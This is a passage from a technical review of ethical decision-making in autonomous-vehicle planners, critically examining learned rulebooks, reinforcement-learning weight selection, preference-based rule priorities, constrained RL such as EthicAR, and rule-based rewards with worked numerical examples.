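Across nine types of scene, the learned rules did better than the expert rules in five and worse in two with replayed traffic, and better in six and worse in one with reactive traffic. A neural network that scored trajectories directly reached only 0.79 and 0.81 overall. The learned rules also beat the expert ones when other programs proposed the trajectories, so their advantage does not depend on PDM-Closed's proposals.

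The gains are small, and the one loss in reactive traffic was near vulnerable road users. nuPlan's score combines safety with progress and comfort, so it is hard to say what this means for a cyclist. The test also gave the planner the other cars' recorded movements for the next four seconds, which a car on the road has to predict.

Designers still influence the learned rules when they choose the scale for measuring each predicate. When "and" joins two rules, the lower score decides. Suppose one trajectory scores −0.2 because it is uncomfortable, and another scores −0.3 because it passes a cyclist too closely. The planner picks the uncomfortable one. If the designers had measured clearance on a scale that turned the −0.3 into −0.15, the planner would pick the close pass. The scale of each predicate therefore works like a hidden weight. The full set of 124 if-then rules is also much harder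 to understand than any single rule, so an inspector would need software to see how they interact.

### What safe driving cannot teach

A collection of good drives contains almost no information about crashes. At the American rate of one fatal accident per million hours, nuPlan's 1,300 hours would contain an average of 0.0013 fatal accidents even if nobody had filtered them out. Xiong and colleagues hope to add accident data as more becomes available.

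Thresholds learned from safe drives reflect where people usually drive, which may not be where the danger begins. In the cyclist example, a pass at 0.9 m had an 11.5% chance of contact, so 88.5% of such passes would end without contact and could enter the recordings as good driving. If most drivers passed that closely, the learned minimum gap would be near 0.9 m. More recordings of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Showing that 0.9 m is too close would require data on collisions and near misses, or a model of how cyclists wobble.

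In recordings of safe driving, drivers hardly ever have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a car, so the data cannot show which collision the planner should avoid first. The data also do not show what a car should do after a collision, the situation that Cruise's software got wrong. Someone has to write those rules or find other data to learn them from.

### Weights that change with the situation

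Software can change the weights of an existing cost function while the car drives, instead of learning new rules. If it can choose any weights, it might choose dangerous ones. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz, 2024) therefore lets a learning agent choose only from a catalogue of weight sets optimised in advance.

The controller steers a simulated Volkswagen T7 along a racing line, using a set of seven numbers that includes weights for distance from the line, speed error and jerky driving. An optimisation program tried about 450 sets with two goals, staying on the line and holding the target speed. It kept those for which no other set did better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The final catalogue has 26 sets, some suited to straights, some to curves and a few to both.

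Every 1.6 seconds, the agent uses the car's speed, its recent errors and the next three seconds of track to pick a set. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for small errors in both position and speed. With rewards for position alone, it could have learned to stay on the line by standing still. After training, it did better overall than any single set in the catalogue, even on a Las Vegas track not used in the optimisation or training.

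Zarrouki and colleagues call the method safe because each set passed two tests when the controller used it alone for a whole drive. The car kept within the controller's limits, for example on acceleration, and never strayed from the line by more than a fixed distance. This does not prove that switching between sets is safe, because one set could leave the car at a speed or angle that the next set never handled in its own tests. To support their safety claim, they show that an untrained agent, whose choices were more or less arbitrary, drove about as well as a controller tuned by an expert. However, the agent used only some of the sets, so it tried only some of the possible switches. The tests also measured how well the car followed a line, not how much risk it posed to anyone.

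An ethical planner could use a catalogue in the same way. Suppose the catalogue contains two weights on delay for the cyclist example, 0.0001 and 0.0005 per second. Waiting has a risk cost of 0.0013 and takes 20 seconds longer, so its total cost is 0.0033 with the lower weight and 0.0113 with the higher one. The wide pass costs 0.0073 and the close pass 0.0123, whatever the weight on delay. The agent can therefore make the car wait by choosing the lower weight or overtake wide by choosing the higher one, but neither weight makes it pass close. The people who write the catalogue set these limits, and the agent's choice within them depends on how others write the reward. If the reward penalises a 20-second delay more than the added risk of overtaking, the agent will learn to choose the higher weight whenever it is stuck behind a cyclist.

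*A Reinforcement Learning-Boosted Motion Planning Framework* (Trauth, Hobmeier and Betz, 2024) gives the agent more freedom. The agent works with Frenetix, a planner from the Technical University of Munich that generates several hundred trajectories and follows the best-scoring one that passes a collision check. At each step, the agent can raise or lower each weight within a preset range. It receives the planner's calculations, including the risk to the car and to others, so it can detect, for example, that all the trajectories on the left have become more dangerous.

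The agent's reward depends on reaching the destination without a collision, on progress and speed, and on the risk to the car and to others. The reward falls when the agent moves the weights far from their defaults. The researchers trained the agent on T-junctions for about 24 hours and report fewer collisions, better risk management and more completed drives than with fixed weights. But the reward is itself a sum of terms that someone has to balance. If it counted the risk to the car's occupants twice as heavily as the risk to others, the agent would learn to adjust the planner's weights accordingly, and an inspector who read only the default weights would not notice.

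Langmann, Tokarev and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Adaptation for Sampling-Based Motion Planning in Agile Autonomous Driving*, returned to a catalogue, this time for simulated races against another car. It has three weight sets, all chosen by hand. The table shows some of the weights, and how often the car collided when it used one set throughout against an opponent that did not react:

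| | Nominal | Aggressive | Close driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on collision risk | 100,000,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Weight on being close to the opponent | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Weight on leaving the racing line | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 14.4% | 29.1% |

With the nominal set, the car never crashed but needed 20.7 seconds per overtaking manoeuvre. An agent that switched between the three sets also had no collisions, and it cut overtaking time by up to 60%. Unlike an agent with a fixed set, it could briefly use a weight that would have been reckless for a whole race.

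As Langmann and colleagues write, the planner's worst-case behaviour stays predictable because it can use only these three sets. But two of the sets cause frequent crashes when used alone, so limiting the planner to these three does not by itself keep the car safe. The planner's hard constraints cover speed, acceleration, curvature and the edge of the track, while collision risk is only a term in the cost function, so the absence of crashes depended on the agent choosing well. Their test had 260 scenarios, and even 260 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 1%.

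A catalogue limits the planner to weights that someone has already considered. In a doctoral thesis, Rosbach instead trained a neural network to predict suitable weights from all the trajectories the planner had sampled. Later versions also used earlier planning cycles to keep the car's behaviour consistent. *Motion planning for off-road autonomous driving based on human-like cognition* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) derived weights from how people drive in the desert.

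Engineers can also change weights without learning them from data. The test system in *PlannerForge* (2026) lets them ask for a driving mode in ordinary language, such as "Comfort", "Sporty" or "Safety", and fills in Frenetix's 13 weights. "Safety" sets the weights on obstacles and predicted movements to their maximum. This makes the weights easier to set but may also hide them, because someone who asks for "Safety" accepts another person's view of what the word means.

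### Learning which rule comes first

DriveJudge, described earlier, learned from people which rules apply in a scene. Chang and colleagues learn which rules should take priority. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to set priorities among the 19 rules in their benchmark, ScenicRules, so they sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups:

| Group | What its rules are for |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | preventing direct harm to road users |
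| Road compliance | keeping to the layout of the road |
| Safety-enhancing | making traffic safer and smoother |
| Precautionary | reducing risks that may arise later |
| Social interpretability | making the car predictable to others |
| Progress | reaching the destination |
| Comfort | giving passengers a smooth ride |

The right priority order depends on the situation. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road compliance, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. To find an order automatically, the algorithm starts with a default ranking and a set of trajectory pairs, each marked with the trajectory people preferred. It tries swapping each pair of groups in the ranking, keeps the swap that most increases agreement with those preferences, and repeats this until no swap increases it further.

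Here is a small example with invented data. Suppose three groups cover road compliance (R), clearance (C) and predictability (P), and people have compared ten pairs of trajectories. In each pair, one trajectory breaks a rule from one group and the other breaks a rule from another group. Four pairs set C against P, and people put P first in three of them. Three pairs set R against C, and three set R against P. In both cases, people put R first in two of the three. The default order is R, C, P:

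| Order | C against P | R against C | R against P | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, P (default) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| R, P, C (swap C and P) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| C, R, P (swap R and C) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 10 |
| P, C, R (swap R and P) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 10 |

The algorithm swaps clearance and predictability because this raises agreement from 50% to 70%. No swap in the next round improves on this, so it stops. No order could match all ten answers, because people disagreed. The algorithm also counts every pair equally, so it would choose an order that made one more mistake about pedestrian safety if that order made two fewer about lane position. Chang and colleagues limit this danger by fixing the safety-critical group at the top of the order.

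They tested the method on the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which has 92 scenarios. For each pair of trajectories, they used a statistical model to combine the annotators' answers into one preference and checked whether the rulebook agreed:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Default rulebook | 80.9% |
| Default order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest trained on the answers | 82.3% |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping neighbouring groups only | 85.1% |
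| Separate order for each scenario, any swap allowed | 86.0% |

The default order came from people's judgement rather than from this dataset, but it did nearly as well as the random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference in only about 84% of cases, so there was little room for improvement.

The results for separate orders are less impressive than they look. The researchers tuned the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another, and agreement rose by less than one percentage point, but they describe no such test for the separate orders. They also left progress and comfort out of the experiment with separate orders and fixed the top group, so only four groups could change places, giving 24 possible orders per scenario. Picking the best of 24 for a given set of answers will usually raise agreement somewhat, even if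 the order means nothing. A car in a new situation would also need a way to recognise which learned order to use.

One of the swaps could cause problems if a planner applied it more widely. In a scenario where several pedestrians came close to the car, the default rulebook ranked swerving away to give them more room above holding course. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem by approaching, so the algorithm ranked predictability above the group that includes clearance. A planner using this order might also hold its course when the car itself was coming too close. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should distinguish between these two cases, which would probably help more than any change in the order.

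The wording of the rules also matters. Checking whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed the rulebook's preference in 69 pairs and lowered agreement by two points. This was a larger change than tuning the thresholds produced.

Chang and colleagues also used the benchmark to search for failures in two simple driving programs. One follows a given path by fixed rules, and the other learned to drive by trial and error. The scenarios included 200 ordinary ones and 27 based on collision reports from California. In the table, severity is the average of their power-of-two score, which runs from 0 if the car breaks no rules to 1 if it breaks all of them:

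| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: fixed rules / trained | Severity: fixed rules / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% / 96.9% | 0.127 / 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 86.4% / 97.7% | 0.124 / 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% / 96.5% | 0.470 / 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% / 92.7% | 0.265 / 0.105 |

The trained program broke every rule at least once. It did worse than the fixed-rule program in ordinary traffic but better in near-accidents, perhaps because a program that follows a given path has few ways to avoid a sudden obstacle. In one scenario, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path. Depending on the starting values, the car either hit the vehicle or swerved off the road. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday driving, since the search looks for failures and counts a run as one even if the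 car breaks only a minor rule. Neither program used the learned priorities, so the test does not show whether a car would drive better with them.

### Whose preferences should count

If planners learn from people's preferences, someone has to decide which people to ask and what to ask them. The largest attempt so far to collect such preferences is the Moral Machine experiment, in which more than two million people from over 200 countries and territories made about 40 million choices in trolley-like dilemmas. Some choices were between an athlete and an overweight person, or between an executive and a homeless person. Chan and colleagues report the objection that software that merely sorts people into such categories may violate basic human rights. If a country made the German ban on personal features law, a manufacturer could not lawfully use a preference for saving the executive there, no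 matter how many people shared it.

Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about general settings instead of individual victims. Chan and colleagues argue that choosing one setting for all situations can meet the German commission's condition of lowering everyone's risk equally, because nobody knows in advance whom the setting will affect. Geisslinger's survey on sharing risk asked about two anonymous strangers for a similar reason.

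Averaging people's preferences can produce an unfair result even when the question they are asked is lawful. Suppose 90 of 100 people drive and want a weight on delay of 0.0005 per second, while ten cycle and want 0.0001. The average is 0.00046, above the 0.0003 at which the car stops waiting behind the cyclist, so it overtakes. The cyclists bear much of the added risk but have little influence on the result. Chan and colleagues warn that following the majority could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Using different settings for different regions would reflect local views better, but they see a risk of moral relativism, since local views can also be wrong.

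The philosopher Jason Millar proposes letting the person in the car choose. He compares this to medicine, where doctors need a patient's informed consent. The comparison works for risks that passengers take on themselves, as in the tunnel version of the trolley problem. It works less well for overtaking, because the passenger would also be choosing a risk for the cyclist, who has not consented.

A survey by Chan and colleagues shows how much a person's position affects their ratings, and how easily such numbers can mislead. It asked 520 people to rate how bad it would be for a car's perception software to mistake one kind of object for another, on a scale from 1 (as bad as mistaking a car for a bus) to 1,000,000. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine being either a passenger or outside the car. Those who imagined being outside rated mistaking a person for road at about 320,000 on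 average, compared with about 55,000 for those who imagined being passengers.

One would expect the outsiders' numbers to protect pedestrians better, but they did the opposite. When the researchers put each group's numbers into the software and tested it on street photographs, it overlooked this many people within the car's braking distance:

| Source of the numbers | Braking from 50 km/h | Braking from 30 km/h |
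|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 | 77 |
| People outside the car | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 599 | 81 |
| Standard rule (all mistakes equally bad) | 745 | 90 |

This happens because only the ratio between the costs matters. By the same expected-loss calculation as in the dog and street example, the software reports a person when the probability is above b / (a + b), where a is the cost of overlooking a person and b is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers choose 50,000 for a and 5,000 for b. The threshold is then 9.1%. If people outside the car choose 300,000 and 60,000, it rises to 16.7%. They care more about both mistakes, but the software is more hesitant to report a person because their cost for a false alarm is higher relative to their cost for overlooking someone. The result was similar for women, who also gave higher numbers than men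 for mistakes involving people.

Chan and colleagues think participants probably did not foresee this. Many found the survey challenging, and some wrote that they could not judge the consequences. The researchers do not recommend using the numbers in cars, and suggest that future surveys show people what their answers would lead to. Comparing whole trajectories, as in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, is easier, but viewers cannot see how likely a collision was. A car that passes a cyclist at 0.9 m without touching them looks harmless, even though the chance of contact was 11.5%.

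Experts can calculate the consequences of the numbers they choose, but those numbers also reflect someone's preferences. Engineers adopted the standard rule in perception software because it makes the fewest mistakes overall, which is itself a choice of values, and the survey participants clearly disagreed with it. The rule overlooked more people than any group's settings did, though all the groups' settings produced more false alarms. The weight on delay in the Munich planner and the reward in a learning agent also reflect choices of values.

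This does not mean that a survey should replace the experts, because knowing how to calculate a risk is different from having the right to impose it. Regulators could first rule out settings that discriminate unlawfully or leave anyone with too much risk. Experts could then work out how the remaining settings would affect each group of road users, and the public could use those results to choose a setting. In the cyclist example, a limit of 0.01 on anyone's risk would exclude the close pass before the public voted. People would then decide how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, and the survey would need to include enough cyclists for their answers to affect the outcome.

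## Training a driving policy under a limit on ethical risk

The planners described so far compare trajectories using an explicit formula or ranking. Other researchers train a neural network, called a policy, that takes in the current situation and outputs a driving action. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and receiving higher rewards for better results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that this training optimises long-term results instead of copying observed behaviour, so the policy might drive better than people do.

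Someone still has to make the ethical choices, but makes them during training rather than in the car's software, by deciding what to reward and how much risk to accept.

### A reward and a separate limit

The simplest way to teach safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward after a collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail when an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but the policy loses a little reward for every moment without progress, and over a long wait these losses can exceed the collision penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy loses 1 point for each second it stands still and 50 points for a collision. If the wait would last more than 50 seconds, driving into the obstacle scores better.

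Constrained reinforcement learning keeps risk out of the reward and limits it separately. The policy π should earn as much reward J as possible while its expected cost D stays within a limit η:

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

D is the total cost of a drive, averaged over many drives, with later costs counting slightly less. During training, a multiplier λ links the cost to the reward. The policy tries to maximise J − λ·(D − η), and the training software regularly adjusts λ:

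new λ = λ + step × (D − η), or zero if this is negative

Suppose λ is 1.00, the limit is 0.6, the step is 0.1 and recent drives had an average cost of 1.2. That average is 0.6 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.06 to 1.06. Each unit of cost now counts slightly more against the policy. If the average cost later falls to 0.4, the next update lowers λ to 1.04.

The multiplier λ acts like a weight in the Munich planner, but engineers don't have to choose its value. If engineers doubled all the rewards, a fixed penalty would count half as much by comparison, whereas λ would rise until the policy met the limit again.

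### How EthicAR learns

Li and Okhrin used this method to train EthicAR. At each step, its policy chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Another program turns these choices into a smooth trajectory, and two standard controllers operate the steering and pedals to follow it. The policy receives the state of its own car, two points on the route ahead, and the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists.

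In ethical mode, the cost combines the Munich planner's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm, but not its responsibility term. In selfish mode, only the risk to the car itself counts.

A single snapshot shows where a cyclist is and how fast they are moving, but not whether they have been wobbling. EthicAR therefore uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries forward information from earlier moments. The cost depends on predictions of where other vehicles will go, but the policy never receives these predictions. Li and Okhrin believe the memory helps the policy learn to anticipate those movements itself.

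Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the policy could easily learn too little from them. EthicAR stores past moments and returns most often to those whose reward or cost the network predicted badly:

priority = q/(1 + q) × reward error + 1/(1 + q) × cost error

Here q is the reward error divided by the cost error, kept between 0.2 and 5. A routine moment with a reward error of 0.4 and a cost error of 0.1 has a q of 4 and a priority of 0.34. A near miss with a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 2 has a priority of 1.68, so with prioritisation at full strength, the method picks it about five times as often. Each repeated moment then counts for less in the update, to keep the network from overestimating how common near misses are.

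### Results in 75 held-out scenarios

Li and Okhrin trained the policies in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. Training lasted 1.5 million time steps, or about 42 hours of driving at a tenth of a second per step. They then tested the policies on 75 other scenarios. To find out which parts of EthicAR mattered, they also trained versions without the memory, without the replay of rare moments, and with the cost as a plain penalty in the reward instead of a limit. The table shows the average computed risk and its spread at a limit of 0.6, where a limit applied:

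| Version | Cost counted | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EthicAR | ethical | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Full EthicAR | selfish | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Without replay of rare moments | ethical | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Without memory | ethical | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |
| Plain penalty, no limit | ethical | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
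| Plain penalty, no limit | selfish | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.040 ± 0.012 |
| Reward only | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |

Most of the improvement came from including any penalty for risk. Even a plain penalty for the car's own risk cut the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.164, presumably because most collisions endanger both parties. The full version in ethical mode lowered it to 0.071.

The difference of 0.028 between ethical and selfish mode is less certain, because it is well within the spread of either result. When Li and Okhrin raised only the limit, from 0.6 to 0.75 and then 1.0, the selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.099 to 0.157, then fell to 0.119. Both changes are larger than the difference between the modes, and the second was a fall even though the limit had risen. In ethical mode, the risk rose with the limit, as expected, from 0.071 to 0.088 to 0.099.

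The benefit of the ethical cost also depended on the rest of the training method. In the full version, ethical mode posed less risk to others than selfish mode at all three limits. In the versions without memory or replay, it posed more risk in five of six comparisons. When Li and Okhrin trained with the ethical cost and a limit of 1.0, all versions earned similar rewards, but only the full one met the limit. Training a policy under a limit therefore doesn't ensure that it stays within the limit, even on average.

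Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car's occupants, because the ethical version had the lower risk to its own car. This was true at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish version had the lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. In the Munich tests, the ethical planner slightly increased harm to its own occupants.

In one test scenario, which resembles the cyclist example, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind, while the reward-only version and the versions without memory or replay tried to overtake with little room. In another scenario, EthicAR had the right of way but let a vehicle turn in ahead of it, and two of the other versions crashed. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the car drives this way. EthicAR may also have stayed behind the cyclist more to avoid the oncoming traffic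 than to protect the cyclist. Its risk estimate treats a close pass as free of risk if the expected paths don't overlap, and the figures in the table come from the same estimate.

All these comparisons were with learned policies of the same family, so they can't show whether EthicAR drives more ethically than the Munich planner or a rulebook. The latest version of the work is *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, November 2025). It reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts at matched task success, with comfort measures within 5%. The tests cover two interactive benchmarks, and the training was repeated with five random seeds, so the results are less likely to be due to luck. The simulations are closed-loop, but the abstract doesn't mention a rule-based ethical planner among the baselines.

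### What people still set by hand

Li and Okhrin argue that planners such as the Munich one often need careful tuning and rely on predefined policies. EthicAR's training does remove one difficult choice, the balance between reward and ethical cost, but many others remain:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights on average risk, equality and worst harm | 3.33 each |
| Limit on ethical cost | 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0 |
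| Reward for arriving | +25 |
| Penalty for hitting a vehicle | −10 |
| Penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | −15 |
| Weights on speed, progress and jerk | 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05 |

The multiplier scales the whole ethical cost, so it can't change the balance among the three principles. When λ is 1.06, each principle has an effective weight of 3.53 instead of 3.33. Participants in Geisslinger's survey gave equality only about 12% of the weight on average. To match this, engineers would have to change the weights by hand and train the policy again.

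The limit also has no meaning without these weights. Dividing all three weights by 3.33 and lowering the limit from 0.6 to 0.18 would leave the training problem unchanged. A regulator could debate a maximum risk per person, like the one in the Munich planner, but would find it much harder to judge whether an accumulated ethical cost of 0.6 is acceptable.

Li and Okhrin say that simple changes to the weights could give vulnerable road users more protection. They are probably right, but engineers would again be tuning the weights by hand. Reinforcement learning also requires more tuning. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (2025) reports that policies can remain unstable across traffic situations unless engineers finely tune the rewards or training settings.

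The user could choose the limit instead. Li, Yuan and colleagues train a policy for merging into traffic and derive its cost limit from the user's risk preference. The user would also be setting a risk for the drivers already in the lane, just as Millar's proposal to let the person in the car choose would let that person set a risk for others.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ensuring that a policy learns to act in line with several moral values. In its self-driving example, the values are safety, achievement and comfort, and the car behaves differently depending on their order. The method ensures that the policy follows the order, but people still have to choose the order.

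### Why an average limit does not protect each trip

If nine drives each have a risk score of 0.1 and a tenth has a score of 5, the average is 0.59, which is just within a limit of 0.6 even though the tenth drive was very dangerous.

The cyclist example shows that a limit on average risk can encourage uneven behaviour. Waiting had a risk cost of 0.0013, overtaking wide 0.0073, and passing close 0.0123. Suppose the limit is 0.0043. If waiting and overtaking wide are the only options, the policy saves the most time by overtaking on half the trips and waiting on the other half. If passing close is also an option, the policy could meet the same limit by passing close on three trips out of eleven and waiting on the other eight, though good training should avoid this because it saves less time.

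The average also depends on the mix of traffic. A policy that takes too much risk near cyclists can still meet the limit if its training scenarios contain few cyclists. If it later drives in a city with many more of them, its average risk may exceed the limit even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Engineers can train the policy to give more weight to bad outcomes, including rare disasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) trains a risk-averse policy with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the range of possible results instead of only their average. This training doesn't rule out disasters, so the car still needs a runtime veto like those described earlier to reject a dangerous trajectory on a particular trip.

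### Learning ethics from human feedback

Engineers can ask people to judge the car's behaviour instead of writing an ethical cost formula. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for situations in which braking can't prevent a collision. Their network receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including how many pedestrians are in each direction, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The team wrote 200 such scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing.

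Mbrice and colleagues trained two variants, a utilitarian one that should hit as few pedestrians as possible and a Kantian one that should always stay on course. They derive the Kantian rule from Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. This is a crude version of Kant, since the car would have to stay on course even if the way to its left were clear.

Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these ethical theories, compared pairs of drives and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to give each drive a score R that fitted their choices:

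probability of preferring drive A to drive B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

If drive A scores one point more than drive B, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. The driving network's reward weighted these learned scores at 0.7 and a set of preset safety terms at 0.3, so this method also relies on weights that people chose.

The Kantian variant was easy to learn because the correct answer was the same in all 200 scenarios, so a network could get every one right while ignoring the scene. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result only as a check that the training software works. The utilitarian variant had to compare the number of pedestrians in each direction. Its correct answer was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40.

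With human feedback, the utilitarian variant chose correctly in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have been correct in half of the full set of scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained the network directly on the preset reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because 90.3% is a peak during training and doesn't match any whole number out of 40.

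Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. The raters had to say which drive was more ethical, not which one hit fewer people, so they made no mistake if they disagreed with utilitarianism. But the network swerved right and never left. Someone who objects to redirecting harm should object to swerving either way, so the training itself probably failed in part. With only two raters, we also can't tell a common moral intuition from a personal one.

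### Rewards built from rules

Engineers can also write the reward from explicit rules. Abouelazm and colleagues arrange their reward in levels, like a rulebook, to prevent the policy from crashing instead of waiting. If the car arrives, crashes or leaves the road, the reward depends only on that event. Otherwise, it is a sum in which each lower level has a smaller weight. If, for illustration, we halve the weight at each lower level, progress and driving risk each have a weight of 1, lane position and speed have 0.5, and comfort has 0.25. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts a further point.

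The risk term adapts the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so the policy loses reward for coming too close even if it doesn't collide. The policy isn't penalised for running out of time, so long waits reduce its reward less. At junctions without traffic lights, the new reward reduced collision rates by an average of 21% compared with earlier rewards, but it doesn't cover yielding to pedestrians at crossings. Abouelazm and colleagues also kept progress near the top of the order, because a policy that gains too little reward from moving may learn to stand still.

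Other researchers use AI models to apply traffic law during training. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GIFT Associate Professor Songan Zhang's Team Publishes Paper on Traffic Regulation Knowledge-Driven Reward Design* (2026) describes ROAD, a reward that combines vision-language models with traffic regulations to account for responsibility. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy fine-tuned with rules based on Britain's Highway Code. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs throttle and steering commands.

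The model first learned to copy an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. Dagda and colleagues then trained it further with three rules, which they had written in formal logic. The car must suit its speed to the conditions, keep a safe following distance, and slow down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. For each image, the model proposes four actions. A program calculates where each would take the car over a short period and checks the rules that apply:

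reward = (sum of rule scores)/n + 0.05 × (rules kept)/n − (deviation from the expert's action)²

A rule scores +1 if the car keeps it and −1 if the car breaks it, and n is the number of rules that apply. Suppose two rules apply. An action that copies the expert exactly but breaks one rule earns 0 + 0.025 = 0.025. An action that keeps both rules but differs from the expert by 0.5 in throttle earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80, so training favours the second action.

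This formula also contains hidden weights. Keeping a rule instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05 points if only that rule applies, but by 0.68 if all three do. If the expert presses the throttle fully and the car has to release it to yield, the deviation lowers the reward by 1 point. Yielding then earns a higher reward than copying the expert when only the yielding rule applies, but a lower one when all three apply and the car keeps the other two either way. The formula penalises failing to slow for a pedestrian no more than following another car slightly too closely.

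The best of three training methods raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for each rule, which run from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always kept), changed much more unevenly:

| Rule | After copying the expert | After training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Suit speed to conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Keep a safe following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Slow for people with priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

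Before the rule training, the model never slowed for a pedestrian or cyclist when the rule required it. It still passed 92.9% of the checks overall because such situations were a small part of the test. Copying the expert had also taught it poor habits on icy roads, where it followed the speed rule in only 43.6% of cases. The rule training raised this to 100%. Following distance improved least, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to its dependence on what other vehicles do.

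They also retrained the model with one rule missing from the reward at a time and concluded that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. The yielding results don't quite fit this. Failures to yield rose from 0% to 6.1% without the yielding rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. All three rules reward slowing down, so the model may have partly learned to brake more in general. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the other two training methods.

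The tests used about 3,600 recorded images, so the driving model's decisions never affected what it saw next. The yielding check measures only whether the car begins to slow, not whether it stops in time. In both training and testing, a separate AI model identifies what is in each image for the rule checker. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the yielding rule doesn't apply, and the car can drive on without losing any reward or failing the test.
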